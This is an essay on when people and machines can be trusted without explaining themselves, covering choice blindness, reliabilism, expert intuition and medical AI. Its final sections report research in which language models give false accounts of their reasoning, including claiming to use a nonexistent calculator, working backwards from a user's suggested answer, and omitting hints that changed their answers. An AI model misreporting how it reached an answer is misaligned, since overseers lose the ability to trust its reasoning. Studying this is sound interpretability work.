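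An earring that wasn't in the chosen photograph can't have been the reason for choosing it, so those explanations are confabulations. It is less clear what this tells us about the other 12 choices. In a follow-up described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), Johansson and colleagues compared the wording of people's explanations of switched and unswitched choices and found relatively few systematic differences. A listener therefore can't tell a false explanation from a possibly true one by how it sounds. But true and false explanations of similar choices might well use similar words, so the similarity doesn't show that people produced both in the same way. Some people who missed a switch gave reasons that fitted the face they had originally chosen, which suggests that they remembered something about the choice.

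Being fooled can be reasonable, because an experimenter handing you a photograph and saying that you chose it is good evidence that you did. Suppose your vague memory favours face A over face B by 3 to 1, but being handed B favours B by 20 to 1, because experimenters rarely cheat. The combined odds are 3 to 20, so you should be about 87% sure that you chose B. If your memory had favoured A by 100 to 1, the odds would be 5 to 1 that you chose A, and you should suspect a trick. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone could use real memories and still explain the wrong choice.

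A study by Rebouillat and colleagues (2021) points to the same conclusion. They used a brain-computer interface, a system that reads signals from the brain, and sometimes gave people misleading feedback about what they had decided. According to Šekrst and Geld's summary, people's reports reflected both internal evidence and the feedback, and false feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak. People could also be highly confident in a wrong report, which is close to the prediction that Nisbett and Wilson made but never tested.

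Choice blindness supports the view that people interpret themselves much as they interpret others, and it is a serious problem for the view that a sincere explanation must come from observing the choice. But it does not show that every explanation is made up. Choosing between two strangers' faces is quick, has no consequences and may not involve any reason a person could put into words. In studies by Morris and colleagues, people chose between homes with clearly listed features, and their reports of what mattered to them predicted their choices quite well. Rebouillat's result suggests that the two settings differ because someone who has compared prices and floor plans has more inner evidence to go on.

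### Running out of reasons

In an unpublished study from 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy looked at people who couldn't find any explanation for their judgments. They interviewed about 30 students about several stories. In the best known, an adult brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have sex once while travelling. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said that this was wrong. When they gave a reason, such as the risk of a child with a genetic disorder, the interviewer reminded them of the detail in the story that ruled it out. Many students dropped one reason after another but kept their verdict, and some admitted that they couldn't explain it. Both were much less common when the students discussed whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife.

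Haidt calls this *moral dumbfounding*. His view of moral judgment is much like Mercier and Sperber's view of inference in general, with intuition coming first and reasons afterwards. The interviews seem to support him, because if people keep a judgment after all their stated reasons for it have failed, the judgment probably didn't depend on those reasons. The interviews don't show whether it depended on hidden reasons or on a feeling such as disgust.

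Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) argue that the students had good reasons and that the interviewer wouldn't accept them. Readers don't have to believe a story's claim that nobody got hurt, and in real life such an affair could easily do damage. In Royzman and colleagues' studies, most people didn't believe that Julie and Mark had come to no harm. Others thought that breaking a moral norm was wrong in itself, which is also a reason. After excluding everyone who endorsed either kind of reason, the researchers found hardly anyone who condemned the couple without one.

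Maia and McClelland took the same approach with the card game. Closer questioning turned up reportable knowledge that looser questioning had missed, which favours the view that people can report some of their steps. Both studies also share a weakness, which is that people asked whether they agree with a list of reasons may accept some that never crossed their minds when they made the judgment.

McHugh and colleagues, who had reproduced the dumbfounding effect in 2017, made this objection in 2020. They asked people for their reasons before suggesting any, and checked whether people applied the same reasons elsewhere. Someone who condemns Julie and Mark because of a small risk of harm, for example, should also be uneasy about other pleasures that carry a small risk. Few people mentioned harm without prompting, endorsed it and applied it consistently. When the researchers excluded only those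 people, the dumbfounding effect reappeared. This test is fairer than asking people whether they agree with a list of reasons, but it may be too strict. People apply many of their real reasons inconsistently, so someone who overlooks harm in one case may still have been worried about it in another.

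## Whether a conclusion can be trusted when its reasons cannot be given

The students who still condemned Julie and Mark after running out of reasons may have been wrong, but their lack of reasons doesn't show that, because people are right about many things they can't explain. Philosophers mostly discuss this problem using a less upsetting example, a worker who sorts newly hatched chicks by sex.

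### The chicken sexer

Egg producers want only the female chicks, which look almost exactly like the males on the day they hatch. In the story philosophers tell, an experienced sorter picks up a chick, has the impression that it is female, and is nearly always right. She doesn't know what gives her this impression, and may even have a false theory about it, like the fielders who thought they were watching for the top of the ball's flight.

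Reliabilists think her belief is justified because the process that produced it is reliable. The simplest version of their theory, set out in Beddor's *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (2026), requires nothing else. Alvin Goldman, who developed the theory in 1979, noticed that the methods we approve of for forming beliefs, such as seeing, remembering and reasoning carefully, mostly lead to the truth, while wishful thinking and guesswork often lead to error. He left the required success rate vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) suggests it should be well above 50% but needn't be 100%.

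The best argument for reliabilism is that it explains why justification matters. We want true beliefs, and reliabilism counts a belief as justified if the way we formed it tends to produce true beliefs. If justification depended only on having reasons to give, a fluent astrologer could be justified and nearly always wrong. Reliabilism also holds the sorter to the same standard as everyone else. Few people can explain how they recognize their sister's face, but that is no reason to doubt that they have just seen her.

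Real chick sorting is easier to explain than the story suggests. Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar reported in 1987 that beginners sorted photographs of chicks only slightly better than chance, but did about as well as professionals after reading a short set of instructions. The instructions drew on an expert's knowledge of where to look and what shape to look for. So even if a worker can't give the reasons for a judgment, someone who studies the work may be able to find them.

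### Norman and Truetemp

Laurence BonJour objected to reliabilism in 1980 with the case of Norman, a clairvoyant. Norman's power is perfectly reliable, but he has no evidence for or against having it, or for or against clairvoyance in general. He comes to believe, correctly, that the US president is in New York. Simple reliabilism implies that his belief is justified.

BonJour thinks Norman is being irrational. If Norman believes he is clairvoyant, he has no reason to believe it. If he doesn't, as far as he knows he has no way of finding out where the president is, and he should give up his belief about it. In a similar case by Keith Lehrer, a surgeon secretly implants an accurate thermometer in the head of a man called Truetemp and connects it to his brain. Truetemp then has the thought that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside. People can't normally feel the temperature that precisely, and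 he has no reason to think he is different.

The chicken sexer is usually in a better position than either man. The hatchery finds out each chick's sex as it grows up, so she probably knows that she is nearly always right. That gives her a reason to believe that this chick is female, and BonJour can accept that reason even though it didn't produce her impression. The two sides disagree about a sorter who has never learned how her chicks turned out. Reliabilists say she is still justified, while BonJour would say that, as far as she can tell, she is guessing.

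Goldman replies that Norman has evidence against his being clairvoyant. If he were clairvoyant, he would surely have noticed by now that he kept having unexplained beliefs that turned out to be true. Beddor tests this reply with a clairvoyant baby, who is too young for the lack of such a pattern to count as evidence. The baby believes through clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen, and Beddor is inclined to think the baby's belief is justified.

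This explains well why Norman seems irrational, but it complicates reliabilism, because a reliable process is then not enough to justify a belief that the person has evidence against. Goldman tried to explain such cases in terms of reliability too. Roughly, a belief loses its justification if the person could also have used another reliable process that would have led them to drop it. Suppose Dina sees a red sculpture, and a museum employee tells her that it is white under a red light. Believing the employee is a reliable process that would have led her to drop her belief, so she is no longer justified. The curator then explains that the employee was thinking of a different exhibit. Dina can still use the process of believing the employee, so Goldman's rule wrongly implies that she still isn't justified.

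Jack Lyons instead adds a condition for beliefs that a person doesn't infer from other beliefs. To be justified, such a belief must come from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, and whose reasoning, if any, the person can't introspect. On this view, hidden steps don't prevent a belief from being justified. The sorter's trained eye probably meets this condition, but Truetemp's implant doesn't.

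Reliabilists also have to say which process they are talking about, because the same judgment can be described as the product of several. Philosophers call this the generality problem. A nurse's judgment that a newborn has sepsis comes from intuition, but also from nurses' intuition and from this nurse's intuition about newborns, and each may have a different success rate. Anyone who cites a track record faces the same problem, because they have to decide which past cases to count.

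### When something seems true

Reliability may not be necessary for justification either. Beddor describes Renée, whose experiences are just like ours, except that a demon causes all of them in order to deceive her. When she seems to see a tree, there is no tree. Her perception is completely unreliable, but most people think she is justified in believing what she seems to see.

Michael Huemer's *phenomenal conservatism* fits this reaction. On this view, if something seems true to you and you have no reason to doubt it, you have at least some justification for believing it. You don't need to know why it seems true or whether such impressions are usually right. The nurse is therefore somewhat justified as soon as the newborn seems ill to her, even on her first day at work. If it seems to Norman that the president is in New York, he may have a little justification too, but what he knows about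 supposed clairvoyants gives him good reason to doubt it.

Huemer argues that his critics rely on the principle they reject, because they reject it when some argument or example seems right to them. This is a strong objection to the view that seemings never help to justify a belief, but a critic can hold that only some of them do. Peter Markie imagines two prospectors looking at the same nugget. It seems to be gold to one because he has learned to recognize gold, and to the other because he badly wants it to be gold. The second prospector's desire does not seem to help justify his belief.

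The view also gives little guidance on how much justification a person has. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, discuss a puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. It seems to cost 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. About half of the students at some of the best American universities get this wrong, and up to 90% do at less selective ones. On Huemer's view, students who answer 10 cents may have some justification, but not enough to excuse skipping a check that takes a few seconds.

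### What counts as inferring

Paul Boghossian's *What Is Inference?* (2014) sets out a *taking condition*, which is that to infer something, you have to take your premises to support it and draw the conclusion for that reason. Someone who knows that it rained last night may infer that the streets are wet. But a depressed person may think "I'm having fun" and then, out of habit, think about how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought caused the second, but the person didn't infer the second from the first.

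Suppose the colour of a newborn's skin leads the nurse to believe the baby has sepsis, without her taking the colour to be a sign of anything. On Boghossian's account, she has not inferred this, even if Stich is right that something like inference goes on among her hidden states. Her belief therefore can't be justified by the strength of an argument. It needs another source of justification, such as her track record or the way things seem to her.

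The condition explains why we can criticize people for reasoning badly but not for digesting badly. Its main difficulty is one that Lewis Carroll presented in 1895. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is just one more belief, the person seems to need a further inference to get from that belief to the conclusion, and so on forever. Boghossian recognizes this problem. To avoid it, the taking has to be something other than an extra premise, and it is hard to say what.

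### A record in place of reasons

Reliabilists and their critics can agree that someone who knows she is usually right has reason to trust her conclusions. In practice, the question is how much a track record shows. Suppose an expert or a machine has judged 300 independent cases without an error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% when p is 1% and smaller when p is higher. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For any large record without errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

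A record of 300 correct judgments in a row is only limited reassurance, because an expert who is wrong once in 200 cases still has a 22% chance of achieving it. The record also counts as 300 cases only if the cases are independent. If they came from 30 patients, each judged ten times, the record might be little more evidence than 30 cases, which would only put the error rate below about 10%.

The 1% limit applies only to cases of the same kind. If ten of the 300 newborns were premature, the record for premature babies is ten cases without an error, and we can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate for them is below 26%. A nurse may have good reasons to think that premature babies are no harder to judge, but those reasons must come from evidence beyond this record.

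In mathematics, a pattern can hold in every case anyone has checked and still fail later. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many prime numbers there are below a given number, and its estimate is slightly too high for every number that anyone has checked directly. But J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low infinitely often, and the smallest known example has 317 digits. The numbers people can check are all small compared with that, so they are a poor sample of numbers in general. This is why mathematicians wanted proofs of Ramanujan's results even though so many of them had turned out to be right.

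### A useful hunch that is usually wrong

A single success rate can hide two very different kinds of error. Suppose an inspector has hunches about which items are faulty. She catches 80% of the faulty ones, but also suspects 10% of the sound ones. If 5% of items are faulty, then 1,000 items will on average turn out like this:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She suspects a fault | 40 | 95 | 135 |
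| She doesn't | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

When she suspects a fault, she is right 40 times out of 135, or about 30% of the time, because there are so many sound items that the small share she wrongly suspects outnumbers the faulty ones she catches. When she suspects nothing, she is right almost 99% of the time. Overall, she judges 89.5% of the items correctly. She would get 95% right by calling every item sound, but she would never find a fault that way.

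This shows why the generality problem matters. The inspector's judgments are fairly reliable overall, but her belief that a particular item is faulty comes from a process that is usually wrong. She shouldn't believe that the item is faulty, but she should test it, because her hunch has raised the chance of a fault from 5% to 30%. With the same skill, her suspicions would be right 89% of the time if half of the items were faulty.

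### When experience produces skill

Often there is no record to consult. Daniel Kahneman spent his career studying mistakes in intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein studied experts such as firefighters who make good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition but found they mostly agreed. Both accept Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition, and from this they infer two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to contain cues that predict outcomes. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

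Newborns who are developing an infection probably show early signs of it, and nurses soon learn whether they were right. Nurses in one study couldn't at first say how they recognized these infections, but researchers questioned them in detail about particular cases and found a range of cues, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature. Kahneman and Klein doubt that any public information predicts how well a particular stock will do, because the price would already reflect it. If they're right, even years of experience can't teach a trader to find predictive cues in that information.

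Feedback can also mislead. An early 20th-century doctor often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and examined the patient's tongue to check. He was usually right, because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was infecting them himself. His track record would have looked excellent to anyone who didn't know why his predictions came true, but it was worthless as evidence that his intuition could be trusted.

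Experts can also be skilled at one part of their job and not at another. For example, auditors may be good at judging accounts but much worse at detecting fraud. Ramanujan's record looks similar, since his early results on prime numbers were far less reliable than most of his work. Firefighters' experience of ordinary fires may not help them in a skyscraper whose heat shielding has unexpected damage.

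Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is not a reliable guide to whether an intuition is right, because it often depends on how well the information fits together rather than on how good the information is. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure that he could tell how each would do. The results showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

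Greve (2018), in *Skill and Scepticism*, points out that people can make up for misleading intuitions by learning when to ignore them. For example, someone who knows about the Müller-Lyer illusion won't judge its lines to be unequal. Greve calls this *sceptical skill*. If 70 of a person's 100 hunches are right, and she learns to discard 25 of the 30 wrong ones, 93% of the hunches she acts on will be right. But learning which hunches to discard probably depends on feedback too.

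When the cues are weak, simple formulas tend to do better than experts. In a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, formulas were more accurate than professionals in 63, about equally accurate in 65 and less accurate in eight. One reason is that people are inconsistent. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg built a formula from each clinician's past diagnoses and found that it was almost always more accurate than the clinician on new patients. The clinicians evidently had useful knowledge but applied it unevenly.

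Some intuitions have no outcome to check them against. A forum post called *When do intuitions need to be reliable?* separates intuitions that predict something, such as a grandmaster's feeling that White is winning, from those that express what a person finds compelling, such as the feeling that a principle of logic must hold. It argues that it is a mistake to ask whether the second kind is reliable. Whether that is right depends on what one thinks such principles are. If there are moral facts, then the students' feeling about Julie and Mark was either right or wrong, and it makes sense to ask how often such feelings are right, although nobody has an independent way to find out.

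### Whether sudden insights are more often right

Laboratory puzzles do have right answers. In the experiments reported in *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions* (Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues, 2016), people had about 15 seconds to solve each puzzle, then said whether the answer had come in a flash of insight or they had worked it out. According to a university news release, Otto's *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right*, insight answers to word puzzles were correct 94% of the time and worked-out answers 78%. For scrambled pictures, the figures were 78% and 42%.

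Ellis, Robison and Brewer (2021), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, also found that answers reached by insight were right more often than answers people had worked out. They tested more than 400 people. On puzzles that ask for a word that goes with three others, 63% of insight answers were right, compared with 38% of worked-out answers. The gaps were similar on two other tasks.

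The percentages leave out the puzzles that people didn't answer, so they don't show that people would do better if they stopped reasoning and waited for an insight. Suppose one person has insights on 20 of 100 puzzles and gets 94% of them right, while another works out answers to 60 and gets 78% right. The first solves about 19 puzzles and the second about 47. Salvi and colleagues suggest that an insight arrives only once the hidden process is complete, while someone working through a puzzle can guess when time is running out. People also decide for themselves whether an answer was an insight, so they may call it one partly because they are sure of it.

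Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, gave 377 students puzzles about moving matchsticks or coins. Students reported a stronger "Aha!" feeling for right answers than for wrong ones on all four puzzles, though on one the gap was small (2.5 against 2.1 on a five-point scale). The feeling was strongest when a student's first idea was correct, rather than when they had to abandon a wrong approach, so it may partly be a response to finding an answer quickly and easily. If so, the feeling is some evidence that the answer is right, but poor evidence about how the person reached it.

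Experimenters can also make people feel a sudden insight when their answer is wrong. Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, had 150 students study lists of related words and then solve anagrams. For example, some students read words about gardening and then saw the letters of "endanger" arranged to look like "gardener". On 37% of the trials with these misleading anagrams, students gave a wrong answer and reported an "Aha!" moment, compared with 7% to 9% for other anagrams. False insights felt slightly weaker than true ones (5.8 against 6.1 on a ten-point scale), but the difference is too small for anyone to tell them apart.

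A feeling of insight can make a statement seem truer even when the insight is no evidence for it. In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, people rated statements about the world as truer when they had just solved an anagram contained in the statement, and truest when solving it gave them an "Aha!" moment.

Outside the laboratory, the value of an insight seems to depend on the field. In *The Aha! Glow* (2026), McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues reanalysed diaries in which 45 physicists and 53 professional writers had recorded their most creative idea each day and rated it from 1 to 7. Six months later, they rated the same ideas again. Writers at first rated their "Aha!" ideas 1.1 points higher than their other ideas, but the gap was only 0.3 in the second ratings. For physicists, the gap fell from 0.8 to 0.7.

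This fits what Kahneman and Klein would expect, because a physicist can often check an idea against calculations or data, and so has more chance to learn which ideas work. But people rated their own ideas both times, so the study measured changes of opinion rather than the quality of the ideas. The two groups differed in age and sex as well as profession.

### Trusting a computation that nobody can follow

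Juan Durán and Nico Formanek apply reliabilism to computers in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They accept Humphreys's point that people can't follow every step of a complex simulation, but think people can still be justified in believing its results. Their view, *computational reliabilism*, is that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable simulation.

They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. Suppose engineers simulate how a bridge will move in the wind. The engineers can verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against measurements of real bridges. They can also test whether models with different assumptions give similar results, check how well the same methods have worked before, and rely on experts to judge whether the model and its results make sense.

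Unlike Norman, engineers who have done all this have reasons to trust the computation even though they can't retrace it, so BonJour's objection has little force against them. An untested simulation that happened to be reliable would be more like Norman's clairvoyance. In practice, computational reliabilism requires much of what its critics want, which is evidence of reliability that the user can give.

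Durán and Karin Jongsma later applied the approach to medical AI, where the four sources are harder to use. A simulation's equations usually come from a theory, such as the physics of moving air, so engineers can check the program against the theory. A neural network that learned from examples to recognize tumours has no such theory. Its programmers can check that they wrote the training program correctly, but not that the network has learned the right thing, so most of the evidence has to come from testing it on patients.

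### London's argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that such testing can be enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilizes mood. They trust these drugs because patients who take them do better. London concludes that it would be a mistake to demand explanations from medical AI if that made it less accurate. If an unexplained system finds 90 out of 100 tumours and an explainable one finds 80, with the same number of false alarms, choosing the explainable system means missing ten more tumours.

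He also argues that medical explanations are often wrong. Doctors once gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors because irregular heartbeats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them. The reasoning was clear and plausible, but in a trial reported in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

London says doctors should use even an accurate system only for the task on which researchers have tested it. His argument is about whether to trust a result, not whether the law entitles a patient to an explanation.

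One objection is that we may not have to choose between accuracy and explanation. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that a model whose workings doctors could read predicted deaths from pneumonia about as well as the best models they couldn't read. This may not hold for images, where neural networks have had their greatest successes.

### Changed conditions and rare failures

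Caruana's work on pneumonia also shows how a good record can mislead. In the 1990s, researchers trained several systems to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One system, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals had often sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, which had saved them. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home.

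A neural network was the most accurate system, but the researchers decided not to use it because it might have learned the same pattern, or similar ones, without anyone being able to see them. More testing on past patients wouldn't have revealed the problem, because those patients had received the extra care too. As London could point out, predicting who will die under normal care is a different task from deciding who needs that care, and nobody had tested the system on the second task. But the researchers noticed this difference because they could read a rule.

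A system can also do worse in a new place. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used program for predicting sepsis on more than 38,000 stays at a Michigan hospital. Its developer had reported that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the program gave the patient with sepsis a higher score 76% to 83% of the time. In Michigan, the figure was 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The program missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had it. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis, but a hospital that relied on the developer's figures would have overestimated how well the program worked.

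Drugs are an imperfect comparison because aspirin works in much the same way in every hospital, while a program's accuracy can depend on the scanner, the local patients and how staff keep their records. Kahneman and Klein say that formulas are suitable only where conditions are unlikely to change enough to make them obsolete, and that people must keep monitoring them. They also warn that people become less vigilant when a machine is in charge.

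Rare failures are even harder to detect by testing. The antibiotic chloramphenicol destroys the bone marrow of roughly one patient in 30,000, usually fatally. In a trial of 3,000 people, there would be about a 90% chance that no patient would be harmed this way. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 30,000 cases, researchers would need about 90,000 cases without one. Developers of medical AI rarely have that many cases with known correct answers.

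Chloramphenicol also supports part of London's argument. Doctors knew much about how it kills bacteria, but they discovered the danger from reports of patients who fell ill. Knowing the reasons for a result helps with rare failures only when those reasons show what could go wrong, as the asthma rule did. The reasons given must also be the real ones. If a system had relied on asthma but given a sensible explanation based on age and blood pressure, doctors would have had less cause to look for the mistake than if it had given no explanation.

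## Whether an AI model's written reasoning is how it reached its answer

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it described the method children learn at school: 6 plus 9 is 15, carry the 1, and 3 plus 5 plus 1 is 9.

The researchers also traced which parts of the model's internal activity had contributed to the answer, and found a different method. One part of the network estimated the sum at about 92. Another worked out only the last digit, using a learned rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

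The last digit is an intermediate step, because changing it changes the output. The model uses the same last-digit lookup for tasks that don't look like addition, such as predicting the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal that started in 1960. Replacing that lookup with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

They think the model's account is wrong because it learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. Training adjusted the network's weights until it predicted sums correctly, but nothing required its method to match the one taught in school. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, where people carry the 1. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain themselves in much the same way. A teacher who had never seen inside the model would have given the same explanation, so the explanation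 is not evidence that the model can observe its own computation. It still justifies the answer, since anyone who follows it will get 95.

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so unlike the model's explanation of its sum, the chain of thought could help produce the answer. But the answer may not depend on the text, and the text may not accurately describe what happens inside the model. Either problem can occur without the other. A model might reach an answer at once and then write a true account of how it did so, even though the answer doesn't depend on that account. Or the answer might depend on a line in the text, while the text gives a false account of how the model produced that line.

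### A calculation and an imitation of one

The same researchers gave Claude problems to work through in writing. One required the square root of 0.64, and the model really did take the square root of 64 inside the network. Another required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. In one attempt it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation, though their method can miss some calculations.

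In another attempt, the user told the model that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model would next multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and gave 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the parts of the network that represented the user's 4 or the division by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the number the user suggested, the cosine reasoning ended at the new number, but the model got the square root right every time.

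The 0.8 was a real step towards the final answer, because the next line multiplied it by 5. But the text was misleading about where the 0.8 came from. Checking the value would have raised little suspicion, because the true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.76.

These are a few examples from one model, and the researchers already had a good idea of what they would find. The examples show that a model can work backwards from an answer while appearing to work forwards, but not how often this happens.

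### Hints that the text leaves out

Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that features of a prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, could influence a model's answers without appearing in its written reasoning. In the same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or put mistakes in it, and found that the effect on the answers varied a great deal from task to task.

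A common test is to ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint. If the model switches to the suggested answer, researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Unlike a person, a model can answer each version with no memory of the other, so researchers can be fairly confident that the hint changed that particular answer.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed their answer, these models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. The rate also depended on the kind of hint, and was only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency, for example by making it look as if the model had already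 given an answer.

These percentages depend partly on the method used to judge whether a text acknowledges a hint. Young sorted the same 10,276 responses in three ways and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The percentages also depend on whether one checks the reasoning or the answer. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only about 28.6% of their answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. A simpler possibility is that answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning and leave most of it out.

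An explanation that leaves out a hint is incomplete, but the answer may still have depended on other steps in it. Similarly, the shoppers in the stocking study may really have compared the stockings.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for the hint's influence inside three small models using *probes*, simple programs trained to predict something from a model's activations. A probe applied before the model had written anything could predict whether it would switch to the suggested answer about as well as another language model, GPT-5 nano, could after reading the finished reasoning. A probe applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano.

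The comparison put GPT-5 nano, the model reading the texts, at a disadvantage, because it is small and the researchers had removed every text that openly mentioned the hint. The probe's early prediction also doesn't prove that the model being studied had already decided on its answer. A model that is unsure of the answer is probably more likely to follow a hint, so the probe may have detected uncertainty instead. But the researchers also trained probes to identify which answer the hint had suggested. Their accuracy was high at the start of the reasoning, fell to near chance in the middle and recovered towards the end. The hint seems to matter again just before the model answers, even when the text never mentions it.

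### Answers that come before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether a model's answer is present before it starts to reason in writing. They gave five models four kinds of yes-or-no question. For each model and task, they averaged the activations from just before the reasoning began, separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and questions it went on to answer "no". The difference between the two averages gives a direction, w = μ_yes − μ_no. They then scored new questions by how closely the model's activations pointed in that direction.

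The table reports AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model will answer "yes" gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one it will answer "no". Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The accuracy figures are averages over the five models.

| Task | Accuracy without written reasoning | Accuracy with it | AUC before any reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 78% | 80% | 0.99 to 1.00 |
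| Judging social behaviour | 86% | 86% | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Judging sentences about sport | 72% | 82% | 0.81 to 0.96 |
| Logical deduction | 69% | 78% | 0.69 to 0.88 |

On the first two tasks, the reasoning hardly improved accuracy, and the answer was almost perfectly predictable before the reasoning began. Cox and colleagues think answers to the logic puzzles were less predictable because the models worked them out while writing. That is plausible, but some of the results don't fit. Writing helped about as much with sport as with logic, yet the sport answers were much easier to predict. On the logic puzzles, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from writing and was also the most predictable, while the smaller Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and was the least predictable. The probe predicts the model's answer, whether right or wrong, so it will also do badly when a model is close to guessing.

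The researchers then added multiples of w to the models' activations during writing, to push the models towards the opposite answer. This changed answers more often than equally large pushes in random directions did. In one case, a model had correctly rejected a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi as implausible. With the push, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the sentence. Like the people who explained why they had chosen a photograph they had turned down, the model produced a reason to suit the answer.

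Such coherent confabulations were a minority. In a random sample of 200 steered responses, another model judged that 47 had false premises that supported the wrong answer and 40 had true premises but a conclusion that contradicted them. For instance, a model correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. More than half (108) had false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them, so steering often just damaged the reasoning. The researchers also kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, which may have pushed it directly towards "yes" or "no", regardless of the reasoning it had written.

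The models leaned strongly towards an answer before they wrote any reasoning, but reasoning for a different answer could still change it. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with three dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with similar reasoning that supported the opposite conclusion, the models changed between 52% and 78% of their answers about anachronisms, the task where the early answer was clearest.

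All five models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS 20B, a newer model trained to reason at length before answering, the probe did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms. Steering had barely more effect than random pushes, even on anachronisms. The researchers suspect that such models' answers depend more on what they write. This kind of steering may also not work well on them.

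### Removing one sentence at a time

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (March 2026), Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 models, including some of the most capable at the time. They had each model reason in writing, then deleted one sentence at a time and asked for an answer based on the rest. If deleting each of two sentences out of six changes the answer, the model needed 33% of its steps. They also gave the model each sentence alone to see whether it was enough to produce the original answer. The table shows some of the results for classifying reviews as positive or negative and for solving school maths problems.

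| Model | Reviews: steps needed | Reviews: steps that were enough alone | Maths: steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% |

Most general-purpose models needed under 18% of their steps on these two tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 74% to 88% on five of the six tasks in the study, and 24% on medical exam questions. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. The developers of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had used it to teach those models to reason.

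The figures for o4-mini are questionable. The review stayed in the prompt, so a capable model should have been able to answer without any of the reasoning. But when o4-mini got the review with one sentence of reasoning, it repeated its original answer only 1.6% of the time, while guessing between the two possible answers would match about half the time. The most likely explanation is that o4-mini often gave no answer that the researchers' program could read, and the program counted this as a change. The researchers did find a similar error in how their program read Claude's answers about news topics. Correcting it cut the share of steps that Claude seemed to need from 73% to 3.5%.

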